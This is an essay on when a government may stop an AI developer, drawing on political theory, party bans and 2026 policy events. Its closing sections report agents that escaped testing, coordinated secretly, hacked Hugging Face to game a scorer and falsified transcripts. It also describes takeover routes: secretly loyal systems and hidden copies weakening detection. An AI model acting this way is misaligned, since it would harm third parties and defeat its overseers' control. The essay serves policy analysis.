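# When a government may stop an AI developer: the state's duty to protect its institutions, the evidence required and the limits

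## What it means for a government to stop an AI developer

An AI developer is a company or other body that trains advanced AI models and decides how people may use them. Some people hold that a government may stop a developer whose systems could overpower or disable the state, because the purpose of government is to protect the state. The claim became a practical matter in the United States in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and the White House asked a rival developer, OpenAI, to hold back a third. By the end of September, members of Congress had proposed one bill to let officials shut down dangerous systems and another to ban the most powerful kind.

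"Stopping" can mean pausing AI development or using a "kill switch". Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted a pause. They also object that lawmakers who want kill switches have not said clearly who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

### Models, weights and agents

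A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, banks of specialised chips adjust the weights over weeks or months until the model predicts text or solves problems well. A shorter stage called post-training then adds skills and teaches the model what to refuse. Inference means running the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can do this, even without the developer's consent.

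A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Many now work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier models usually run on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers reach them over the internet, so the developer can cut off customers' access. Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and nobody can then recall the copies.

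A stop order is a binding government order to suspend the training, release or use of an AI system, or all of a developer's work.

### Five kinds of action

Stopping an AI developer can mean delaying a release, suspending access to a model already on the market, halting training, ordering the developer to cease work, or bringing it under state control. These measures differ most in what the developer can still do afterwards.

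A delay keeps a finished model from the public for a time. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied, but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". During such a delay the weights still exist, the chosen partners can use the model, and the developer can keep testing it and training its successor.

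It is debatable whether the GPT-5.6 delay was an order. OpenAI called it voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's case, where the company had no choice. When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied having cleared anything. The official's statement in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said "No such permission is required or granted," and the official pointed to a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of AI releases. But Leicht's reading in *Locked Down*, an essay on the growing role of the security services in AI policy, is that developers go along with requests that have no law behind them, partly because their own products alarm them and partly because they fear what the administration would do if they refused. If that is right, a request can have much the same effect as a stop order without facing the same legal tests.

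Suspension takes away a model that people already use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the main example, the June order that required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would create a standing power of this type. A suspension does more immediate damage than a delay, since customers may have built their work around the model. But it is easy to undo, because the weights stay in place and the developer can restore access once the order lapses. A suspension also doesn't stop training, so by the end of a long one the developer may have a stronger model than the one the government objected to.

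A halt to training prevents new models but leaves existing ones running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore separates the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training, and notes that limits on training matter less once dangerous systems exist. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes what a halt would involve. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation and monitor chips to detect violations. They would also restrict some research, because better methods could undermine the threshold by making general-purpose systems more capable or by letting developers spread a training run across many sites. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, governments would also have to monitor inference, either by detecting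 forbidden uses or by checking that chips ran only approved models. According to the paper, it would be far easier never to train such a model.

The ban now before Congress, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, includes a halt of this sort. The bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would require federal approval before later systems were deployed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The pause would apply to every developer, whereas an order against only one would leave its rivals free to train and could simply change which developer leads.

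An order to cease work applies to the organisation itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break its prohibitions. MeriTalk describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and ends its business for good. Even after dissolution, the engineers keep what they know and can work elsewhere. The weights are property, which ordinarily passes to creditors and owners when a company dissolves, so an order that does not cover the weights may only transfer them. The bill deals with part of this problem by having the new department supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, a term the bill defines broadly enough to include systems that match human abilities across many tasks.

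A government can take over an AI developer without stopping its work, since the models, staff and training runs can all continue under different direction. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would have federal officials develop oversight options for the most extreme cases, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists "potential nationalization" among them. Outright seizure is rare in these discussions, though. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats it as the most extreme of a range of options, and argues that the word "nationalization" obscures separate questions about who keeps a model, who decides on its release, who may use it and who has final authority. It expects the United States to move in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then conditions on training runs and releases, then classified work and government-directed use of computing capacity. It expects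 seizure to become a serious option only if all these measures fail, or after a crisis.

A workable way to tell stopping a developer from taking it over is to ask whether the government can only forbid actions or can also direct them. The power to block a release does not by itself let an official make the developer build a surveillance tool or hand over its model weights. The line can still look arbitrary, since a government that controls releases already holds part of an owner's power.

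Which action would help depends on the danger. If customers might misuse a model, suspending access would address the danger, but halting the next training run would leave the existing model available to them. If an agent might escape the developer's control during internal testing, delaying its release would help little, because it is already running inside the company. If one group of people might command a system stronger than the state's own defences, a government takeover of the developer would only put a different group in command of the same system.

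### Stopping without taking over

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes a model in which a government can stop an AI developer but gives up the power to seize it. One or more corporations develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Investors from all over the world, including foreign governments, may buy shares. The corporation remains subject to the law of its host country, which Bostrom mostly takes to be the United States. That government can block unsafe products, require staff vetting, and "even shut down development of more advanced models" until the developer meets safety and security standards.

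Bostrom suggests that the same government could commit not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Other measures would discourage the government from breaking these promises. The company could place data centres in several countries, so that no single government could seize them all. A group of countries could also each hold a cryptographic key and periodically send signed messages to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough of the messages arrived. No single country could halt the project by withholding its messages, but a large enough group could if the US government tried to confiscate it.

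Bostrom has two main reasons for separating these powers. The first is that a nationalized project can go ahead with only the government's approval, whereas under open investment, the corporation and the government both hold significant power, which may make an extreme concentration of power less likely. The second is fairness to the rest of the world. Americans are about 4.2 percent of humanity. If they shared a nationalized project equally and everyone else got nothing, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. Bostrom guesses that the figure for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. This gap is small, so it gives the fairness argument only limited support, although Bostrom expects taxes on the company's profits to widen the gap. A stop order doesn't raise this fairness question because it doesn't change who owns the company.

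The separation is less clear in practice than on paper. Data centres abroad are harder for the host government to seize, but also harder for its officials to inspect, or to switch off if the company defies an order. Widespread shareholding gives influential people a motive to resist confiscation, and much the same motive to resist a long shutdown. A shutdown that never ended would cost investors about as much as confiscation, so it matters a good deal that the standards are ones a developer can actually meet. Bostrom also concedes that ordinary regulation would fall behind if AI advanced very fast. For that case he suggests closer ties, such as government representatives inside the company or a public-private partnership, which would bring the government nearer to directing the work.

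Stopping a developer is still different from nationalizing it. A person can favour a strong state power to stop developers and also oppose nationalization, both because they believe nobody should hold this technology unchecked.

### The argument in five premises

The case for stopping a developer in order to protect the state can be set out as follows.

1. The state has the authority and the duty to protect its institutions from being overpowered.
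2. A developer's systems could overpower those institutions, or let someone else do so.
3. The developer cannot be relied on to stop itself.
4. A government stop would reduce the danger.
5. The costs of the stop, including the risk that the government abuses the power, are proportionate to the danger.

If all five conditions hold, the government may stop the developer. The institutions are the bodies through which a state governs and changes its rulers: the legislature, the executive, the courts, elections, the armed forces and the police.

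The first premise is about what the state is entitled and expected to do, not how well it would do it. Defending the country, for example, is a government's job even though governments have lost wars. A reader can therefore fully accept the premise and still reject the conclusion, and several people in the present debate take roughly that position.

Leicht accepts that officials have "arguably even a genuine duty" to bring frontier AI under control and that the security risks are real, but objects to giving that control to intelligence agencies and political appointees, and wants power shared with civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. This objection concerns the consequences of a stop. The White House official's insistence that release decisions rest with the companies suggests a different starting point. A government can believe it has a duty to defend itself and still think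 orders unnecessary, provided that developers hold back when asked, as OpenAI did in June. Sanders and Casar deny that developers will. In Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they recall that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to halt if their technology outran their safeguards, and say that none has taken meaningful steps to honour the promise.

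The premise about the threat depends on the word "could". The Sanders-Casar bill would ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", whether or not anyone intends to use it that way. A critic may accept that a system has some such capability but object that the chance of its use is too small to justify a ban. Deciding how large the chance must be, and what should count as evidence of it, is part of defining the trigger, which is the finding or event that permits a stop order.

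A government has to consider separately, for each kind of stop, whether it would reduce the danger and what harm it would do. A two-week delay needs far less justification than dissolving the company, but it also achieves less. Proportionality also requires comparing a stop with milder measures. If testing a model before release would remove most of the risk, a ban on training it is hard to defend, however serious the threat.

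Someone who distrusts talk of the state protecting itself could still support the same stop order, because Bostrom's host government may also block a product simply to protect the public from foreseeable harm. Governments already withdraw medicines and ground aircraft for that reason.

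## Why protecting the state is called the government's core task

The argument's first premise is that the state has a duty to protect its own institutions. This goes further than ordinary safety regulation, such as grounding an unsafe aircraft, which protects passengers rather than the government's survival. If the premise is right, officials may have grounds to stop a developer that has broken no rule and hurt nobody.

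### Remit and ability

Calling this task a "core competence" of government would be ambiguous, because "competence" can mean authority or skill. Lawyers use the first sense when they say a court is competent to hear a case, meaning that the law assigns such cases to it. Managers use the second sense. C. K. Prahalad and Gary Hamel made "core competence" a business term in a 1990 *Harvard Business Review* article, where it refers to the know-how that lets a company outdo its rivals. The phrase could therefore mean that governments are entitled and expected to protect the state, or that they are good at protecting it.

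Constitutions, laws and public expectations provide the evidence that protecting the state is the government's job. The US Constitution requires the federal government to guarantee each state a republican form of government and to protect it from invasion, and every president swears to "preserve, protect and defend" the Constitution. These sources don't show how well the government does the job, which has to be judged from its staff, budgets and record. Doing a job well also doesn't give anyone the authority to do it. A security firm may guard a warehouse better than the police could, but it still has no right to search the neighbours. Similarly, the fact that developers know their models better than officials do doesn't settle who should decide how much danger the public has to accept.

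A government also remains responsible for a task when it fails at it. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The breach was strong evidence that the government was bad at guarding the files, but guarding them remained its job, even after the work moved to the Defense Department. The same distinction between responsibility and ability appears in a discussion under the LessWrong post *the us government may find it difficult to seize control*. Its author agrees that the government "will care a lot" about advanced AI, but expects it to struggle to get control and to know whether it has succeeded.

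### Hobbes, Locke and Weber

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), published as the English civil wars were ending, is the classic statement of the duty. Hobbes argued that people without a common power over them live in constant fear of each other, so they authorise a sovereign to keep the peace. In his view, the sovereign's duty is therefore "the procuration of the safety of the people", and safety includes the ordinary comforts of life.

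Hobbes also worried about private power. He argued that a subject who keeps more servants than his estate needs is forming an unlawful faction, because someone the state protects "needeth not the defence of private force". His list of the diseases of a state included wealth that monopolies had gathered into a few private hands. It also included a great number of corporations, which he compared to worms in a man's entrails. The word "corporation" then covered self-governing towns as well as trading companies.

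Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. A government that protects them badly therefore keeps its claim to obedience, losing it only when it cannot protect anyone. Hobbes also let the sovereign alone judge what threatens the peace, with no appeal, which few people who accept the state's duty to protect would accept today.

John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), treated political power as a trust that rulers hold for the public good. Because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything, he gave the executive prerogative, the discretion to act for the public good where the law is silent and sometimes even against it. In his example, officials may pull down an innocent man's house to keep a fire from spreading. A stop order against a developer that has broken no law would be similar, since the reason for it would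 be the danger to others rather than wrongdoing by the developer.

Locke was wary of this power, though. He thought the reigns of good princes had been the most dangerous to liberty, because later and worse rulers claimed as a right what people had allowed the good ones to do. He also held that the people judge whether a ruler has used prerogative for their benefit. So his theory supports acting quickly in an emergency, but requires that someone other than the ruler can judge the action afterwards.

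Writers on AI more often borrow from Max Weber. In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber defined the state by this means rather than by a goal because states have pursued almost every goal imaginable. Under this definition, an organisation that cannot suppress private armies is no longer a state, but the definition doesn't establish a duty to prevent that. Such a duty needs a reason like Hobbes's or Locke's, that people are safer or freer under a working state than without one.

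Weber's definition is also too narrow for AI, because it concerns only physical force. An AI system that corrupted the vote count or disabled the courts' computers could cripple a government without using physical force. The government's remit is therefore better defined by the institutions the state must protect than by the monopoly of force.

Libertarians doubt that the state serves the public by protecting itself. An article in Mises Wire, the Mises Institute's online magazine, quotes the economist Murray Rothbard's view that a state fears above all "any fundamental threat to its own power and its own existence". Rothbard had a point, since officials can easily confuse a danger to themselves with a danger to the country. But the state's duty is to protect the executive as well as the elections and courts that people use to remove or restrain officials. A government that stopped a developer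 to avoid losing an election would damage an institution it has a duty to protect.

### The private army argument

Two commentators applied this thinking to AI developers in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by announcing a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers federal systems.

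In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson started from a comparison made by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Taking the comparison literally, Thompson argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every reason to destroy the company. If AI is on course to become that powerful, he reasoned, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the military, and the United States cannot tolerate "an independent power structure" of that kind. He concluded that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei.

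The economics writer Noah Smith agrees in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, using Weber's idea to argue that if a private militia can defeat the state, the state can no longer make laws or keep the public safe. Smith notes that many people in the industry expect frontier AI to become more powerful than all nuclear weapons combined, so a company that demands full control over it is in effect asking to own nuclear bombs. His comparison also suggests that a developer could become too powerful to tolerate long before it could overthrow the government. The owner of a single bomb could not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop the owner from destroying a city.

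Both arguments are largely predictions about what states will tolerate. Thompson writes that "might still makes right" and that the argument does not depend on any belief in American democracy. A dictatorship would also refuse to tolerate a rival, but that wouldn't make its refusal right. Thompson quotes a better reason from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should control the military. Voters can remove elected leaders, which supports a democratic government's authority, but this reason weakens as a government becomes harder to vote out.

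The comparison with a private army also does not favour stopping a developer over taking it over. Smith expects states to "try to seize control of frontier AI in some way", and Thompson's first outcome would let the developer carry on under the government's authority. By contrast, Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, argue that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI that can outsmart and outcompete humanity. Writing for the campaign group ControlAI, they call such a system an "enemy from within" that might seize power from the US government on its own or help the company that made it do so. If they are right that nobody could control it, moving it from a company to a government would not remove the danger. An effective ban would, and it would also satisfy Smith's concern about private armies.

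### Four cases compared

Governments already shut down organisations for very different reasons. The table compares an illegal private army and an anti-democratic party with two cases from ordinary regulation.

| Organisation | What the state protects | What officials have to show | How the organisation can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private army | The state's control of armed force | That it exists without permission | By getting permission, which the state can refuse |
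| Party seeking to abolish democracy | The constitutional order | An anti-democratic aim and, in Germany since 2017, some chance of success | By giving up the aim |
| Unsafe reactor or airline | Neighbours, workers and passengers | Unsafe equipment or conduct | By correcting the fault |
| Failing large bank | Depositors and the financial system | Too little capital, or an inability to pay | By raising money in time |

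A government may stop a private army simply because it exists. In *Presser v. Illinois* (1886), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Herman Presser, who had led about 400 armed men through Chicago without the governor's licence. Illinois did not have to prove that the men meant to attack anyone.

Governments sometimes act before harm occurs even when the state itself is not under threat. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. No accident had happened, and the concern was how the owner ran the reactor, not any danger to the state. The commission allowed a restart in 1989, once the owner had replaced managers and retrained staff.

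Regulators can close a bank even if its managers are honest, because its collapse could bring down others. US law generally requires them to put a bank into receivership within 90 days after its tangible equity, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, falls to 2 percent of its assets. The rule lets them act while the bank can still pay its customers. They usually keep the useful parts running under new control, so this is closer to a takeover than to a stop order.

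An AI developer doesn't fit neatly into any row. Like the bank and the electric company, it usually means no harm, but it could threaten the same institutions as a private army or an anti-democratic party. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction between checking whether a company's AI products are safe and defending the country against what hostile people, or a model that has escaped control, might do. They call these "two different challenges" that overlap because both involve the same companies and tests.

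It makes sense to treat the defence of institutions separately because safety regulation depends on the state still functioning after an accident. Zelikow and colleagues point out that if public testers found catastrophic risks that far outweighed a product's usefulness, its maker would face liability that could bankrupt even the largest company. That threat deters a company only if it expects the courts to be working after a disaster. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause, courts award damages and legislators change the rules. A disaster that disabled the courts and the legislature would also take away the means of recovering from it.

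This reason applies to few AI dangers. Smith also imagines an angry teenager who bypasses an AI agent's safeguards and has it order a lethal virus from a laboratory. Millions might die, which would easily justify strict regulation. But unless the outbreak stopped the government from functioning, officials would justify that regulation on public safety grounds, without needing a theory of the state's self-defence.

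### Banning parties in Germany

Democracies' experience of defending their institutions comes mostly from dealing with political parties. Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had fled the Nazis to the United States, named the approach in "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights", a two-part article of 1937. He saw fascism as a technique for gaining power more than a set of ideas. Fascists used free speech, free assembly and elections to destroy the system that granted them these rights. He argued that democracies should therefore legislate against the technique, and suspend some rights temporarily if necessary. Several of the laws he surveyed dealt with private armies, including Britain's Public Order Act of 1936, which banned political uniforms and quasi-military organisations.

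The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had argued the opposite in 1932. He wrote that a democracy that defends itself by force against the will of the majority has ceased to be a democracy. This is a serious objection to banning a popular party. It matters much less for an AI developer, which has no voters. A stop order may greatly harm the developer's customers and shareholders, but it doesn't remove anyone's representative from parliament.

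West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, adopted a form of militant democracy. It declares unconstitutional any party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Only the Federal Constitutional Court can rule a party unconstitutional, so a government cannot ban its opponents by decree.

The government asked the court to ban the Communist Party in 1951, and the court did so in August 1956. By then the party was weak, having won 2.2 percent of the vote in the 1953 federal election. The judges held that a party was unconstitutional only if it took an actively belligerent, aggressive stance against the existing order, and that an objectionable programme was not enough. But a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. The court dissolved the party, ordered the confiscation of its property and prohibited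 substitute organisations.

In January 2017 the court refused to ban the extreme-right National Democratic Party (NPD). The judges found that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people and was working systematically towards it, but they saw no specific and weighty indications that it might succeed. The party had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament, and it had won 1.3 percent of the vote at the last federal election. The judges expressly abandoned the 1956 view that a party's chances did not matter. They required that success appear possible, but not that the danger be imminent, since the purpose of a ban is to act early.

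In 2003, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Turkey's dissolution of a party with far better prospects, the Welfare Party. It had led a coalition government, and the court thought it had a real chance of governing alone.

Germany has since added a milder measure. A 2017 amendment lets the Constitutional Court cut off a party's public funding because of its aims, without having to find that the party might achieve them. In January 2024 the court cut off public funding to the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years.

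### Would an AI developer have the potential to succeed?

The German rule covers parties that seek to abolish democracy, and few developers could be accused of that. If officials had to prove such an aim, they could not act against a developer that was about to lose control of a dangerous system by accident. Nuclear regulators can act against a utility without proving that it wants a meltdown. For such accidents, it makes sense to keep the German rule's requirement of potential without its requirement of an aim.

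Leaders of an AI developer who deliberately set out to seize power would probably hide that aim. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how they could build systems that are secretly loyal to them. The paper also undermines the German court's way of measuring potential, which looked at members, money, votes and offices. These mostly measure how many people support a party. According to Forethought, advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed, so a developer with no popular support might still succeed.

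Officials would therefore need other evidence. The nearest equivalent to a party's membership is the number of copies of a model that the developer has the computers to run. The equivalent of its seats in parliament is those copies' access to military networks and government systems. Officials would also have to show what the model can do, which institution it could disable and why existing defences would not prevent that.

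In March 2026 such a case would probably have failed. Even Thompson, who wanted Anthropic to submit to the government, thought current models were "obviously not yet so powerful" as to rival the military. By November it was less clear that the case would fail. Paul Christiano, a former head of the US government's AI Safety Institute who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave his estimates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover within that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and considerably higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

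A 10 percent risk surely counts as possible, but Christiano's figure was a personal forecast about the whole industry, and mostly about systems that did not exist yet. The German court asks for specific indications about the party before it. The forecast is therefore a better argument for investigating than for stopping any particular company. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano drawing a similar conclusion, that it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. Such an investigation needs access to the developer because much of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company that made it, whereas anyone could look up the NPD's election results.

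The slowness of court cases is a further difficulty. The NPD case lasted just over three years and the Communist case nearly five. The judges in 2017 could wait because a party's growth shows up in election results and they could still ban it later. A developer's strength might grow between one training run and the next, and the government might then be unable to act. This is a reason to accept weaker evidence than the German court required, or to allow a temporary order that a court reviews quickly.

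A return to the 1956 rule, which disregarded potential, would go too far. It would let a government close a small company with no capable model simply because its founders talked about replacing the state. The German funding rule suggests a compromise in which weak evidence of potential justifies an inspection or the loss of public contracts, but the government needs much stronger evidence to halt a developer's work.

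### The objection that officials lack skill

Many people doubt that officials could make such judgments well. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) notes that Americans worry about AI but are sceptical that the government can regulate it, and agrees with them. However, the article mainly opposes a proposal for a government-run AI model to compete with private ones, and building a good model takes more skill than deciding whether someone else's is dangerous. Aviation inspectors, similarly, do not have to be able to design an airliner.

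Still, inspectors need considerable expertise. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a government would find it very difficult to match the companies' technical competence, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The companies can pay much higher salaries with money from investors who expect enormous profits from advanced AI, and Krueger thought correcting the imbalance would take a long time. But he thought the first step was probably to hold the companies more accountable and regulate them more seriously.

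Zelikow and colleagues accept that agencies may lack the expertise and equipment to do all the testing themselves, and compare the problem with testing new drugs and large aircraft before use. But they insist that companies "should not grade their own homework". They want governments to build an independent capacity to evaluate the worst risks, beginning with experiments on how people could misuse current models. Governments would also work with outside groups that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research. The evaluators would report the risks and elected government would weigh them against the benefits, so a government could hire or borrow expertise and still make the decision itself.

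*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate competently if it proves necessary. Some developers also want stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, including OpenAI in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

These proposals answer the objection only if there is time to carry them out. Krueger expects a lengthy process. Christiano thinks that overwhelming AI could arrive within a year and that current risk assessment and governance probably could not detect the danger in time. A government that had to act before it had its own experts would make more mistakes. It might stop a harmless system, or clear a dangerous one because it relied on the developer's assurances. These risks are a reason to keep early stop orders short and have outsiders check the evidence,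 but not to leave the decision to the developer, whose own interests could bias its judgment.

### How far "national security" can stretch

Another worry is that officials could call almost anything a threat to the state. Patel argues in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026) that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "national security threat" are so vague that a power-hungry leader could exploit them. Patel finds it ironic that Anthropic has asked for regulation that a future authoritarian could use against the company.

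The US government has already used the phrase "national security" to justify measures far removed from AI. In 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on steel from Canada, a close ally, on the ground that imports threatened national security. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, saw the same tendency in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In an essay that Smith quotes in Noahpinion, Ball agrees that private firms probably should not set military policy through their contracts, but says the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the deal. In his view, threatening the company's whole business showed every other company that the government would take whatever it needed for national security.

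A narrower definition would require officials to name the institution in danger and explain how the developer's system could disable it. Neither Canadian steel nor Anthropic's contract terms would meet that requirement. The military had lost the use of Anthropic's model for two purposes, and it turned to OpenAI instead. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who decides the limits of acceptable use. Thompson might reply that the designation was aimed at the power Anthropic was going to have. In that case, officials should present evidence of that power rather than evidence that a supplier has been difficult.

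Courts can also make a vague phrase more precise over time. "Free democratic basic order" is hardly clearer than "national security", but when Germany's Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952, it defined the phrase by a list of elements, including human rights, independent courts and the right to form an opposition. In 2017 it narrowed the list to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. But the German judges heard the evidence themselves and made the final decision on each ban. American courts usually defer to the president on national security, so a narrow definition would have little effect unless Congress wrote it into law and told judges to apply it.

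## How an AI developer could threaten national institutions

The argument's second premise is that a developer's systems could overpower the state's institutions, or let someone else do so. This could happen in four main ways. Only one of these, a coup, requires the developer's own people to plan to seize power.

| Route | Who acts | What they gain | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems with aims their developer did not intend | Computers, money and influence that nobody can take back | The executive's ability to enforce its orders |
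| Coup | The developer's leaders or a few insiders | Command of force without human supporters | The loyalty of the armed forces and police, then the elected government |
| Attack by outsiders | Criminals, terrorists or foreign states using the model | The power to shut down services or hold them to ransom | Electricity, hospitals or payments, and the agencies that run them |
| Dependence | The developer, usually within the law | A say over public policy | Elected officials' freedom to decide |

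### Loss of control

A developer loses control when one of its AI systems pursues aims the developer did not intend, in ways the developer cannot correct. In the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Christiano discussed how such a system, even though it has no soldiers, could endanger a government. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his view that the system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the system could also spread confusion, so that ordinary people would not know whether to blame the AI, a technology company or the government.

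The government could still issue orders in that situation, but police officers, power companies and data-centre staff would have to carry them out while hearing conflicting accounts of who was in the right.

Christiano sets a high bar for calling something a takeover. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he describes AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots". He says Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. An AI system that escaped and stole money would fall far short of this, and the police could treat the incident as a crime.

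### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence about loss of control comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. Some of the agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

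Early reports described a single system that had strayed from its task. Two later accounts superseded those reports. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

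Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal system they all used. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed this kind of activity in late May. It also says the leaders who handled a security problem on July 5 did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The leaders had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and testing resumed.

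On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a message board that one of them had set up, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent acted as coordinator and sent others hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

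By July 12 the agents had run programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They had also obtained a limited amount of private data and the credentials for the company's internal messaging. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. The company disclosed the attack on July 16.

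OpenAI had still not noticed the activity. Between July 13 and July 19, agents turned to the company's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check their method too. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

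### From a company's servers to a state

The incident shows that AI agents can organise on a large scale and attack a third party without any person telling them to, even after recognising that the action is probably forbidden. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then continued. The developer learned of the attack late, which matters to a government that relies on developers to report such incidents.

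The incident is much weaker evidence that AI agents could overpower a state. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the agents sought political power or attacked a government, and the defences of an ordinary company, Hugging Face, stopped them. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the agents' transcripts, but these were small, easily noticed trials. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, because their target was the scorer.

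This reassurance covers only part of the incident, because the investigation was limited mostly to July 7 to 13 and left out the following week, when agents were inside OpenAI's own network. The investigators also gave much of the reading of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra compares the attack with the simple cheating by single agents that researchers had documented six months earlier, and writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. To go the rest of the way, agents would first keep a hidden group of copies running on the developer's computers, which Cotra thinks they will probably be able to do within six months. The group would then draw in newer and more capable models and weaken the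 systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control how the company built later models. If governments and armed forces fully depended on those models by then, the group could seize power by force.

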